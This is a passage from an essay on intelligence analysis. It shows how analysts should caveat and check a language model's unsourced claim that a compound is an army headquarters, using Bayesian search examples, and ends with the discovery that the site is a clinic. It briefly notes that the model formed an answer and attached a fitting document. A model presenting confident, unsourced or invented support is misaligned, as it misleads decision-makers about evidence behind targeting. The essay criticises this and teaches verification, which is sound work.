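ODNI's Directive 206 says these statements become more important as sources grow in number and complexity. This report has only one source, but the statement is at least as important here, because readers can't tell from a confident paragraph about supply lines how little evidence supports it.

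### Whether readers take notice

The honest descriptor is over a hundred words long, and an officer with many files to read may skip it. Some evidence on how officials respond to such information comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it.

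The researchers interviewed analysts and officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials made decisions about a fictional threat to an election. Some of the intelligence came from an imaginary AI classifier. The officials examined this intelligence much more closely than they would have examined other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they asked for confirmation from other sources. They thought the AI's findings were a good reason to start an investigation but not enough on their own for high-stakes action.

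These officials clearly did not ignore AI's involvement. But they knew researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed the officials' behaviour, and they had a technical expert in the room to answer questions. The study also excluded tactical decisions, such as whether to strike one building. An officer reviewing a long queue of targets might behave more like the artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept".

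More technical detail didn't help everyone. A minority of the officials wanted to know how the developers had trained and tested the system. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, while others dropped out of parts of it. One official admitted knowing too little about AI to feel confident deciding. An interviewee warned that detailed information about a tool could instead lead decision-makers to give it too much weight. A model's name, version number and test score could easily have that effect on someone who doesn't know what they mean.

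Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the information in layers, with a plain assessment for everyone and technical detail for those who ask. For the compound, the main text could contain two sentences, with the full descriptor in the endnote:

> A language model described the compound as a logistics headquarters from memory. We have found no document that supports this.

The second sentence must not move to an annex, because it is the part that should stop an officer from relying on the claim.

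Another of their proposals would work badly for a claim from memory. Analysts would reduce a system's technical measurements to accuracy and consistency over time, then combine the two into a single "statistical confidence" rating. That could suit a program that sorts photographs, because the analyst still has the photographs. For the compound, the rating would hide the absence of a source.

Most participants in the study also thought that a finished report usually needs to say only that AI was used, since the analyst is responsible for weighing the system's error rates before writing. But an analyst can't judge how reliable a source is if they don't know what it is, so they have to tell the reader about that uncertainty.

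Readers are probably most likely to skip a caveat that never changes. "This report contains AI-generated content and may include errors" could appear under any report, and it doesn't help an officer decide what to do about this compound. The Cipher Brief warns that analytic standards can turn into a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise", and pasting the full descriptor under every minor claim would quickly lead to that. The analyst should keep the full descriptor for claims that support a judgment, and make the line in the main text specific to the claim. An agency could test whether this works by giving officers the same file with either a general or a specific caveat and counting how many in each group ask for a photograph before approving the target.

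### Searching only for agreement

The analyst now looks for a document and starts by searching for the compound's name together with "logistics headquarters". The search finds a 2016 magazine article that calls the compound the army's logistics headquarters.

Suppose the analyst had a 95 per cent chance of finding such a document if the compound is a headquarters today, and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't. The second figure is fairly high because an old description may once have been true and websites copy one another. Finding the article multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. The model's test record of 40 per cent gives starting odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67. The article raises them to 1.58, a probability of 61 per cent.

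Even this probably gives the article too much weight. The model may have learned the claim from that article, so a false claim from a model is more likely to have an agreeing document than a false claim picked at random. If the chance of finding such a document for a false claim is 70 per cent instead of 40, the article multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1.4, and the claim is still more likely false than true.

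Finding nothing would have been far more informative, because it would have multiplied the odds by 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, and cut the probability from 40 to 5 per cent. But an analyst who wants agreement will tend to try new search terms until something matches, and will seldom record the searches that found nothing.

This repeats the model's mistake of forming an answer and then attaching a document that fits it. The entry would look much better because the magazine article is real, unlike the colonel's, but it would still contain no information from the past ten years about the compound.

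### Searching for newer and contrary records

It is better to search for who has used the site most recently. The analyst leaves out "logistics headquarters" and looks for the address in local registers, planning notices and newspapers, in the local language and starting with the newest. They also search for uses that would make a strike a disaster, such as a school or clinic.

Suppose that if the compound is still a headquarters, there is a 3 per cent chance of finding a recent record that shows another use, perhaps because of a mistaken address. If it is no longer a headquarters, the chance is still only 50 per cent, because many such changes leave no public trace. The table compares the possible results of the two searches.

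| Result | Chance if it is a headquarters | Chance if it is not | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing document found | 95% | 40% | Multiplied by 2.4 |
| No agreeing document found | 5% | 60% | Divided by 12 |
| Recent record of another use found | 3% | 50% | Divided by 17 |
| No recent record of another use found | 97% | 50% | Multiplied by 1.9 |

After the magazine article, the probability was 61 per cent. A recent record of another use would reduce it to 9 per cent, while a careful search that found no such record would raise it to 75 per cent. Such a search would support the claim almost as much as the magazine article does.

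All these figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that, once we know what the compound is, the result of one search doesn't affect the chances in the other. The 50 per cent depends on the place. In a province that publishes hardly anything online, it might be 5 per cent, and finding no contrary record would then be very weak evidence.

Knowledge of the region can also help an analyst catch outdated information. Defcros News (2026) describes an Army AI tool that drew on outdated material while helping to prepare a test on doctrine. The user caught the error only because they knew the subject. Someone who had followed the army in this case for years might remember that it moved its depots in 2021, but the analyst has no such expert to ask.

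### The cost in analyst time

Checking the reference took twenty minutes, and the first search took ten. The wider search takes two hours, including translating a few pages, so the total is two and a half hours for one sentence the model produced in seconds.

Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI output by hand could use up the time that AI saves. They cite an estimate that AI could save an intelligence analyst more than 45 days a year on tasks such as transcription and research. Forty-five eight-hour days are 360 hours. If each claim a model made from memory took two and a half hours to check, checking 144 claims a year, or about three a week, would use up those 360 hours.

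An analyst can't do this for every claim a chatbot makes, and most claims don't need it. If a claim supports no judgment and warns of no danger, the analyst can leave it out. If a report mentions the compound only as a landmark beside a road, the compound's function hardly matters. But a claim that could help put a building on a target list should always get the wider search. If there isn't time, the analyst should say so in the descriptor and ask for a photograph before anyone acts on the claim.

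### The clinic

Near the end of the two hours, the analyst finds a list of public clinics that the provincial health department published in March 2024. It includes a clinic at the compound's address, with an opening date of January 2024.

The list came out more than a year before Larkspur 3.1's cutoff date, but the analyst can't tell whether the training data lacked it, older pages outnumbered it, or the answer was a guess.

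The list needs the same scrutiny as any other source. A government at war might describe a military building as a clinic to protect it, and the army could have kept part of the site. The analyst compares twenty other entries with recent photographs and finds that nineteen are right, which supports a B for reliability. They also order a new photograph of the compound, which shows ambulances and a queue at the gate but no military vehicles. Because the photograph is independent of the list, the credibility number can be 1. The resulting grade of B1 applies to the health department's record, not to the model.

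The main text of the report now reads:

> The walled compound on the river road is a public clinic that opened in January 2024. In 2016, a magazine described the site as an army logistics headquarters. We have withdrawn our earlier judgment that a strike on it would delay supplies to the northern front.

The endnote gives the department, the title, the date, the page and the place where a reader can find the list, followed by this descriptor:

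> The provincial health department runs the clinics on this list, so it was in a position to know about them. Nineteen of the twenty other entries we checked were correct. The list is relevant because it gives the compound's address, but it does not mention the army. It is more than two years old, though a photograph from 4 September 2026 is consistent with a working clinic. Neither source rules out some military use of the site.

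The sentence about relevance is there because ODNI requires an explanation when readers who open a source may not see why the analyst cited it, and this source shows only a table of clinics.

The source summary statement changes as well:

> The description of the compound as a clinic rests mainly on an official list from 2024, which a photograph from this month supports. A 2016 magazine article describes an earlier use and does not conflict with the list. An untraced answer from a language model described the compound as a logistics headquarters, but we do not count it as evidence.

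The record still lists the model in an appended reference, with a note that its answer of 1 September prompted the search. No part of the finding now depends on the model.

If the first version has already gone out, the analyst should replace the file and also send the correction, with the word "clinic" in its opening line, to everyone who received that version. Hughes and colleagues warn that decision-makers may give too much weight to the first AI-derived report they see, even after human analysts have reached a different conclusion.

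Copies of the old label may also remain in the agency's databases. Pangea Research notes that Standard 206-01 does not require formal citations for internal research holdings, so someone could have copied "logistics headquarters" into a database without the caveat. The analyst should search the databases for the compound and correct each entry, because the next person to compile a target list may start there.
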